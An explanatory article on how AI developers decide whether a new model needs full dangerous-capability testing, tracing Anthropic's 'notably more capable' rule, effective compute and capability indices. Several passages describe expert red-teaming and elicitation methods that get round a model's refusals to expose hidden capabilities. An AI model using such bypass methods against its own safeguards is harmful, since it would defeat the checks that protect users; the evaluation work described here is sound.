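# "Notably more capable": how AI developers compare a new model with earlier ones to decide whether it needs full safety testing

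## What is a comparative capability screen?

A comparative capability screen is a check that an AI developer runs on a new model to decide whether it needs full testing for dangerous abilities. The developer compares the new model with one that it, or sometimes another company, has already assessed. If the new model is clearly more capable, it gets full testing. If not, the developer relies on the earlier result and can release the new model. Anthropic had a detailed written rule of this kind from 2024 to early 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have used looser versions.

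### Safety policies and capability thresholds

These screens are part of frontier safety policies, the published rules a developer follows to test its most capable models and safeguard them against catastrophic risks. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each pledged to write one. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

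*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve developers and found many commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would still score only 54%, which is three times the median.

Most of the policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Other common thresholds concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI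 research. The safeguards may include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block answers about weapons.

Developers cannot always tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

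### What full testing takes

Many thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, which no quick test measures. Assessing this starts with threat modelling, in which staff and outside specialists map the likely routes to harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the team to set out who might attack, what steps they would take, and which limits on the model's abilities stood in the way. The team also had to argue that it had not overlooked any other route with substantial risk.

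The next step is testing. For misuse, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment is a set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete view, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body. The methods that involve people take longer and give better evidence about real-world risk.

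A biology trial gives an idea of how much longer thorough tests can take than quick ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading language models then available as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few finishers, the results were consistent with the models more than doubling a novice's chances of success or reducing them. Leading models were already outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks, so a developer that looked only at quick tests might have expected a much larger effect. The last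 session was in August 2025, and newer models were in use by the time the paper came out in February 2026.

Trials in which participants only write plans are also demanding. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led by Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For most of these fields, the researchers recruited people with a little training in the relevant science and excluded anyone with a completed degree in it. They needed three groups of participants to separate the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one. Two panels of experts, one technical and one operational, graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from the model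 only for radiological weapons, although by one metric the model gave expert-level instructions in the other fields as well.

These results all depend on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and other methods that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* warns that testers who put too little effort into elicitation may badly underestimate a model. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and an attacker may find a prompt that gets round the refusal. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore called for testing versions of the model without safety training, and for taking into account the expert prompting and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could carry out. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated the results of any single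 round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might later get out of a model. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

In 2025, Anthropic said it aimed to finish a full assessment, including the final decision, within about a month. The laboratory sessions in the biology trial alone took twice that long. A developer that releases several models a year therefore has reason to look for a quicker way to decide which ones need a full assessment.

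### The threshold question and the comparison question

A developer can ask two questions about a new model. The threshold question is whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and answering it takes the work just described. The comparison question is whether the model's capabilities differ enough from those of an already assessed model to require a new assessment. Answering this second question takes much less work, since staff can often do it by running the same automated tests on both models.

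In a comparative screen, a developer compares a new model with earlier ones to decide whether to test it against a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this comparison a "relative capability assessment" and puts it first in a sequence of tests. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests the model for particular skills that experts believe attackers need but lack. If the model supplies those skills, the developer can then simulate large parts of an attack from end to end. The Forum adds that developers often run these stages in parallel or go back and forth between them.

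When the screen finds that a new model is not notably more capable, the developer relies on the older model's safety assessment. If the older model fell well short of every threshold, a new model that is only slightly more capable should fall short too. This inference requires that the older assessment was sound and that the abilities the developer compares rise and fall with the dangerous ones. The older model must also have been well below the thresholds, because a small improvement can carry a model over a threshold that its predecessor almost reached. If the older model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, the Forum states that the new model must have similar ones.

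When a new model is clearly more capable than the old one, the old result no longer covers it, but the new model may still be harmless. Positive results on simple early tests call for similar caution. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators begin with tests that need few resources and move to demanding ones when the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. One of its examples is HonestCyberEval, a test that shows the model the segments of code in which the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to find flaws in real-world code, but success is only a weak sign of danger.

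### The five parts of a screen

Any such screen has a reference model, a set of domains, a measure, a margin and a person who decides. An invented release shows how much hangs on each. In January a developer fully assessed a model called Tern 4 and found it below every threshold. In April it put Tern 4.1 through the screen and released it without full testing. It is now July, and Tern 4.2 is ready. Staff have run the same automated tests on all three models, with these scores in percent:

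| Model | Biology | Cyberattack | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 4 (January, fully assessed) | 62 | 41 | 50 | 51 |
| Tern 4.1 (April, screened only) | 65 | 48 | 52 | 55 |
| Tern 4.2 (July, awaiting a decision) | 67 | 53 | 54 | 58 |

The company's rule calls for a full assessment once a model has gained ten points.

The ten-point threshold is measured against a reference model, which is the earlier model, or set of models, that the developer compares with the new one. If the reference is Tern 4.1, the new model doesn't need full testing, because its largest gain is five points. If the reference is Tern 4, it does, because it has gained twelve points in cyberattack. Tern 4, the January model, is the better choice because it is the only one that has had full safety testing. If each release becomes the reference for the next, small gains can add up to a large one without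 ever triggering the rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment.

The domains are the areas of ability that the developer compares. If the developer had tested only biology and AI research, it would have seen gains of five and four points over Tern 4 and no reason to look further. The result also depends on how the developer combines the domains. Tern 4.2 needs a full assessment if the rule applies to each domain separately, but not if it applies to the average gain, which is seven points.

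The measure is whatever the developer uses to express how far apart the models are. Test scores are the simplest kind. Anthropic's 2024 rule used effective compute, which expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Under the same rule, six months of accumulated improvements were also enough to trigger a full assessment. Whatever the measure, the developer has to put equal effort into elicitation for both models. If engineers spent three weeks on prompts and tools for Tern 4 and one afternoon on Tern 4.2, the gap between the models will look smaller than it is.

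The margin is how far the new model must exceed the reference before the screen triggers. Developers have set very different margins. Naver, the South Korean internet company, planned to assess its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In a much stricter example from the Frontier Model Forum, the developer allows no gain at all and checks whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release. For Tern, the right margin depends on how close Tern 4 came to a threshold in January. If it was only just below the cyberattack threshold, even a five-point margin may be too large.

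The final decision may depend on one person's judgement, because scores can be ambiguous and some policies give no number for the margin. In Anthropic's 2025 policy that person was the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, who could order a full assessment even when the numerical tests did not require one. The policy did not give the officer the power to skip an assessment that the tests did require. An officer with the same power at the Tern company could disregard the average and send the model for testing because of the twelve points in cyberattack.

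If the answer is yes, Tern 4.2 gets the full assessment and then becomes the new reference. If the assessors find it well below the thresholds, the developer releases it with the existing safeguards. If they cannot show that, a cautious developer treats the model as if it had crossed the thresholds, as Anthropic committed to do in 2025. A yes doesn't always lead to tests. Anthropic's current policy instead calls for a published analysis of the risks when a publicly released model is "significantly more capable". If the answer is no, the developer releases Tern 4.2 with the existing safeguards and Tern 4 remains the reference. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the margin.

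### The two kinds of error

A screen can wrongly flag a model for full assessment. Testers then spend weeks on a model that is nowhere near a threshold, and its release may be delayed. A screen can also miss a dangerous model, which the developer then releases without the safeguards its abilities require.

With a given set of tests, a developer can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose the Tern company lowers its margin to five points in any domain. Tern 4.1 then needs a full assessment in April because it has gained seven points in cyberattack, and Tern 4.2 needs another in July because it has gained five more. With a margin of fifteen points, neither model gets a full assessment.

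A developer can notice a needless assessment more easily than a missed danger. A needless assessment produces a report, and anyone who reads it can see that the testers found nothing and what the work cost. A dangerous model that passes the screen gets no further tests, including those that would have exposed it. Suppose Tern 4.2 can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network, but the company applied its rule to the average. Its files for July would then record the screen's result as "no", just as they would for a harmless model.

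If the screen missed a dangerous ability in Tern 4.2, it may still be discovered through misuse, outside researchers' tests of the released model, or the next full assessment. In that assessment, the company may attribute the ability to the newer model unless someone also tests Tern 4.2. A developer can therefore count how many of its full assessments were unnecessary, but not how many dangerous models the screen exempted, and a clean record is weak evidence that there were none. To estimate that number, it would have to run full assessments on some of the exempted models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may check earlier findings by running evaluations beyond those their policies require.

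## How did Anthropic's "notably more capable" test work?

Anthropic used the "notably more capable" test from October 2024 to February 2026. A model needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's name for full testing, if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model assessed this way, or if six months of later refinements had accumulated. The test developed from a fixed testing schedule that the company adopted in 2023.

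### The 2023 schedule

In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. It loosely based them on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and planned to test later models for signs that they were approaching level 3. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

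Anthropic promised to run these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to run them every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without further large-scale training. Testing had to begin at either point, without first comparing the model with earlier ones to decide whether it was needed. Staff could start with a simple multiple-choice test and skip the harder tests if the model did badly.

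The fourfold interval was meant to help keep Anthropic from overshooting. Serious tests are slow, and a model can go on improving between them, so Anthropic might have trained a dangerous model before noticing. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that only just set off the warning would need about six times its effective compute to become dangerous. If a model reached the warning level the day after a test, its effective compute would grow at most fourfold by the next test, which would detect it. Its effective compute would still have to grow by about another half for it to become dangerous, so training could continue while staff finished their work.

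If a test gave a warning before the level 3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to have abilities that testers had failed to bring out, the company would stop offering it to new customers and review how existing ones were using it.

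### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The 2023 rules still applied when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The new model beat Claude 3 Opus, the last model to have gone through the full set of tests, on every reasoning, mathematics, science and coding benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. On an internal test in which models fix bugs and add features to open-source software, it solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic still determined that the gain was below the fourfold threshold.

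A model could therefore improve by 26 percentage points on a practical coding test without reaching the margin. Anthropic published no figure for the gain in effective compute, so outsiders could not tell how far short of the margin the model fell. The addendum also does not mention the three-month rule, which required tests however small the gain.

Anthropic tested the model anyway. It said that it still had a lot to learn about how to run such tests and how often, and that it had made voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit to test before major releases. The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and one part measured how much the model helped non-experts with tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly finished version, and METR made a first exploration of the model's autonomy.

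Before testing, staff set scores that would suggest a model was getting close to level 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded none of them, and Anthropic kept it at level 2. In this case, fuller testing was consistent with the comparison. The main reservation is that the testers had a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They used research techniques to get round the refusals, but acknowledged that they might still have underestimated the model's capabilities.

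### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024 the company rewrote the policy and disclosed four lapses under the first version. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates:

- The most recent round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
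- Testers had replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy gave as placeholders, although on one reading they should have updated the policy first.
- In one domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk, and teams had used the three extra days to improve their elicitation. Anthropic doubled the interval from three months to six. In the policy's list of changes, it explained that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

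A more serious problem was that the new policy dropped the sixfold buffer but kept the fourfold interval. Anthropic could not confidently predict how much more compute would make a model dangerous, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. In 2023, the fourfold interval was safe because it was smaller than the sixfold buffer. From October 2024, no such calculation supported the interval, and Anthropic relied on each full assessment to show that the model was far enough from the thresholds.

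Anthropic also said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, did not believe this. He quoted Anthropic's own report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded in the comments that the under-elicitation had been significant, but added that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed it past one. Stein-Perlman agreed with this last point. But the argument works only while models stay far from the thresholds, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

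### The two conditions

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a preliminary assessment to compare a new model with earlier ones and decide whether it needed the full tests. The policy's wording for this step stayed the same up to version 2.2, in May 2025.

The fourfold gain had to appear on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so the measurement would largely leave out later improvements. The six-month condition was meant to cover those improvements, which came from fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure these improvements more precisely.

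If a model met neither condition and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not order more tests, it needed none. The same rule covered existing models. Anthropic might have to reassess a model it had released and never changed, because six months of better prompts and tools can make an old model more useful to an attacker.

Calendar time is a crude measure, since six months of slow work count for as much as six months of rapid progress. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to May 2024 training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. Its informal estimate for improvements after pretraining was another factor of 3 a year. At that rate, six months of such improvements are equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute, well below the fourfold margin. Compute and algorithms together would reach that margin in a little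 under seven months, so at the average pace both conditions would be met at about the same time.

The policy assessed the two kinds of gain separately, so the margin was wider in practice than the figure of four suggests. A model with slightly less than a fourfold gain from pretraining and slightly less than six months of later improvements would meet neither condition, even though its total gain, on Anthropic's estimates, would be nearly sevenfold, more than the whole buffer of 2023. These estimates are rough averages, and the officer could have stepped in.

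### What a trigger set in motion

When a model met either condition, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even if outsiders later improved it with widely available methods. Staff started with the threat models and elicitation that full testing normally involves. Anthropic required at least some basic fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. The tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills an attacker would need. Staff also had to explain the results and check that any low score came from the model's limits rather than a badly designed test.

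They then estimated informally how much elicitation methods would improve and how the same model would score when the next full round began. The screen depended on this forecast because each assessment had to leave enough room for progress before the next one. The company admitted that the effects of such progress were very hard to estimate.

Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make the decision within about a month of the model becoming notably more capable. Staff set out their case in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was good enough. If it was not, Anthropic would apply the level 3 safeguards and do a further assessment to check that the model did not need level 4.

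If an assessment found that a model was just below a threshold, another fourfold gain might be far too much, so the officer could limit further training to a smaller increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. This limit was optional, so the policy did not automatically narrow the margin as models approached a threshold. Anthropic set a tighter limit for cases where a model needed level 3 security that the company could not yet provide. Until that security was ready, Anthropic would not train any other model with equal or greater effective compute.

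### The meaning of "routinely"

The policy committed Anthropic to testing models "routinely" but did not specify how often. Stein-Perlman objected that the six-month condition therefore set no firm deadline, since it took effect only when someone checked it. He wanted an unconditional commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee replied that Stein-Perlman was contradicting himself, because he had just described the policy as already requiring an assessment that often.

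Stein-Perlman replied with an example. If "routinely" means every two months, staff might run a preliminary assessment after five and a half months and find that the model does not yet qualify. They would next check at seven and a half months. With another month for the full assessment, eight and a half months could pass between one completed assessment and the start of the next decision.

Another commenter thought the new rule set when an assessment had to start, whereas the old one had implied a deadline for finishing it. Such a deadline is hard to promise when a company doesn't know how long its tests will take, and the commenter suspected that this explained the three-day lapse. But the commenter agreed that nobody could say Anthropic had promised an assessment every six months.

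Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. The policy set no interval for preliminary assessments, and the month allowed for a full one was only a target. He did not think Anthropic meant to wait longer than six months. He was more concerned that people who compare companies' policies could not state clearly what Anthropic had committed to. Six months seemed fine to him for now, but he expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. By then he would want tests of the final model before its release, although he recognised that these cause delays and tempt companies to rush.

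### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4. The 2023 schedule would have required a new round of tests around then, but the new rule did not. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) records that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* (2025) that the safety tests and the system card were therefore optional.

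Anthropic ran some tests anyway, to track progress and check its assumptions. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same level 3 safeguards as its predecessor, so the main question was whether it was still well below level 4. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology, first long task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Virology, second long task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
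| Hard software problems solved (of 42) | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved (of 35) | 16 | 18 |
| Speed-up achieved in training a language model | 2.99× | 2.84× |
| Speed-up achieved in optimising low-level code | 72.65× | 58.47× |

Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better than the earlier model on some tests and worse on others. The difference in creative biology was far smaller than the margin of error, which was 0.09 for each model. In software, Claude Opus 4.1 would have had to solve 21 of the 42 problems to reach the level Anthropic was watching for. These results fit a small upgrade much better than those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, although Anthropic again gave no figure for effective compute.

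These tests were a weaker check on the decision than the 2024 tests. Anthropic used only automated tests, without trials with human participants or sessions with expert red-teamers. It did not arrange new tests by government partners before release, and it left out its second set of AI research tests and the survey in which staff report how they use the model. The preliminary assessment also relied on automated tests, so if Claude Opus 4.1 had become better at guiding people through practical work in a way that such tests do not detect, Anthropic could have missed it both times.

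By early 2026, the full assessments were also becoming less conclusive. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but reported that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later, it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the "notably more capable" test with one that has no numerical margin.

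## How is the distance between two models measured?

Scores on different tests have no common unit. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may take far more progress than a ten-point gain on a test of factual knowledge, so a developer must convert scores to a single scale before it can state how far apart two models are. Anthropic has used two such scales. Its 2024 policy measured the fourfold margin in effective compute. Since April 2026, its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) have used a general capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score.

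### Effective compute

Anthropic defined effective compute in a footnote to its policy. Effective compute increases by a factor of K when performance on the relevant tasks improves as much as it would from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. The source of the improvement doesn't matter, so doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency counts as a fourfold increase, as does quadrupling compute alone.

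To calculate K, staff need to know how quickly models improve as compute grows. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which they fit to models of different sizes trained in the same way. They usually measure performance by loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower loss is better. A common form of the law is

L = L₀ + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term, A·C^(−a), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

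Multiplying the compute by K divides the removable part by K^a. If the reference model has loss L₁ and the new model has loss L₂, then K^a = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀), and therefore

K = [(L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀)]^(1/a)

Suppose a developer has fitted the illustrative values L₀ = 1.6, A = 0.4 and a = 0.15. It counts compute in multiples of what the reference model used, so C is 1 for that model and its loss is 2.00. The new model has a loss of 1.92, so the removable part of the loss has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32, a ratio of 1.25. Raising 1.25 to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives a K of about 4.4. This exceeds a fourfold margin, so the model needs full testing. If its loss were 1.93, the ratio would be about 1.21 and K about 3.6, and the model would not need full testing.

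A difference of 0.01 in the loss, about half a percent, can therefore determine whether the model gets months of scrutiny or none. K reaches the margin of four at a loss of about 1.925. Near that point, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes K by about a fifth, because the formula raises a small ratio to a high power. The exponent of the fitted curve is also uncertain. If it were 0.17 instead of 0.15, a loss of 1.92 would give a K of 3.7, and if it were 0.13, the same loss would give 5.6. A developer that gets a K of 3.6 cannot safely treat the model as below the margin unless it knows how large these errors are. A cautious developer would run full testing whenever the upper end of the error range reaches four.

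The result also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science datasets, but a weighted average can hide a jump in one domain. Anthropic called the method an open research question and kept the option of replacing effective compute with a similar measure.

### Gains after pretraining

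Effective compute suits pretraining because the model does the same task throughout, predicting text, and staff can measure its loss automatically at any point with little compute. If they have already trained smaller models with the same recipe, they can compare the new model's loss with the curve from those models and estimate when the new model will pass the margin.

The measure works much less well for improvements made after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct answers or completed tasks. This can make it much better at hard problems while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. Tools and longer reasoning can also improve a model without changing its weights, in which case its loss would stay the same.

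Staff could compare scores on tasks instead of losses, but they would have to estimate how well a larger model would do without the improvement. For some tasks, no model could match the improved one without the improvement, however large it was. For example, a model without a search engine couldn't report what happened this morning, however much pretraining it had, so K has no finite value for that task.

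Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to extend the idea to these later improvements. They called their measure the compute-equivalent gain and set out four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the improvement.
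3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. This is only a lower bound, since Toolformer might also have beaten a larger model than GPT-3.

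Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a web browser | more than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 1 |
| Running copies of the model as an agent with a memory | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 |
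| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions | more than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 1 |

Every technique in the table exceeds a fourfold margin on at least one kind of task. Yet Anthropic informally estimated that all improvements after pretraining together were worth a factor of three a year. Both figures can be right because many of these gains are narrow, as the last row shows, while extra pretraining tends to help on all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues warned that a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also could not tell how the gains combine when developers use several techniques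 together, or whether the gains grow with model size.

Anthropic's policy links to their paper in a footnote to its six-month condition. Later evidence suggests that the gains this condition was meant to cover have become more important. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. Every model that raised the top score after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are examples. A forecast from the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

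A screen that looked only at pretraining would probably have missed much of that progress. The study does not measure how much, because reasoning models may also have had better pretraining. The top scores had already begun to rise faster in the spring of 2024, several months before reasoning models became common.

### How a general capability index works

Ho and colleagues built their scale with a simple form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that researchers developed for testing people. As Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* explains, these models relate a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. In the version for AI, each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale:

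expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as ability moves above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability moves below it. The slope s, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly the score changes. In the classic form of the theory, the formula gives the chance that a person answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues applied it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because results for single questions are often unavailable.

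The curve explains why one benchmark can show a large difference between two models and another almost none. Take two models with abilities of 2.0 and 2.5, and three invented benchmarks that all have a slope of 2:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score of the weaker model | Score of the stronger model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |
| 2 (well matched) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
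| 5 (very hard) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |

The gap in ability is the same in all three rows. A developer that used only the easy test might conclude that the models are equally capable.

Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so a computer finds the values that together best reproduce the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third that shares some with each. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

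The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this is false, but used the formula because it was simple. It predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

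Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. At the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

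New data can shift a model's score even if nobody has changed or retested the model, because a single fit produces all the values. A developer that set a margin in index points would therefore have to take both models' scores from the same fit. Otherwise, a revision to the scale could push a model across the margin.

### What a fourfold gain looks like on the index

Ho and colleagues also estimated how scores on their scale rise with compute, which makes it possible to convert one measure roughly into the other. Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

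ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168, so four times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 units. The top score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the best models gained the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute about every five months. Anthropic's own estimates for compute and algorithms imply a little under seven months.

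This conversion offers an outside check on the decision about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Ho and colleagues scored Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. With the average k, this gap of 0.14 is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute. With the lowest and highest k among the three LLaMA families, it is equivalent to 3.2 and 2.0 times the compute, respectively. All three multiples are below four, which is consistent with Anthropic's determination.

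An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that October and scored 1.97. On the same conversion, it was about 2.6 times ahead of the June version, again below the fourfold threshold, but about six times ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Whether it met the threshold would therefore have depended on which of the two models it was compared with.

These figures are rough because they assume that Claude models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's, and because the scores include gains from fine-tuning, which the fourfold condition largely excluded. The uncertainty in k alone has a large effect. When Ho and colleagues used k to estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, their central estimate was a factor of six a year, but the range ran from no reduction to a factor of 50.

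### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

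Anthropic uses the index mainly to check whether its models are improving faster than before, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. Staff plot the scores of the models that set a new high at Anthropic and choose one as a breakpoint. They fit one straight line to the scores up to that model and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of two means progress is twice as fast as before.

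For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. The range is wide because the lines pass through only a few models. With the latest breakpoint, the second line depends heavily on Mythos Preview's own score, which had large error bars. The Claude Opus 4.7 system card shows the size of the jump more clearly. The line through Anthropic's earlier record-setting models rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

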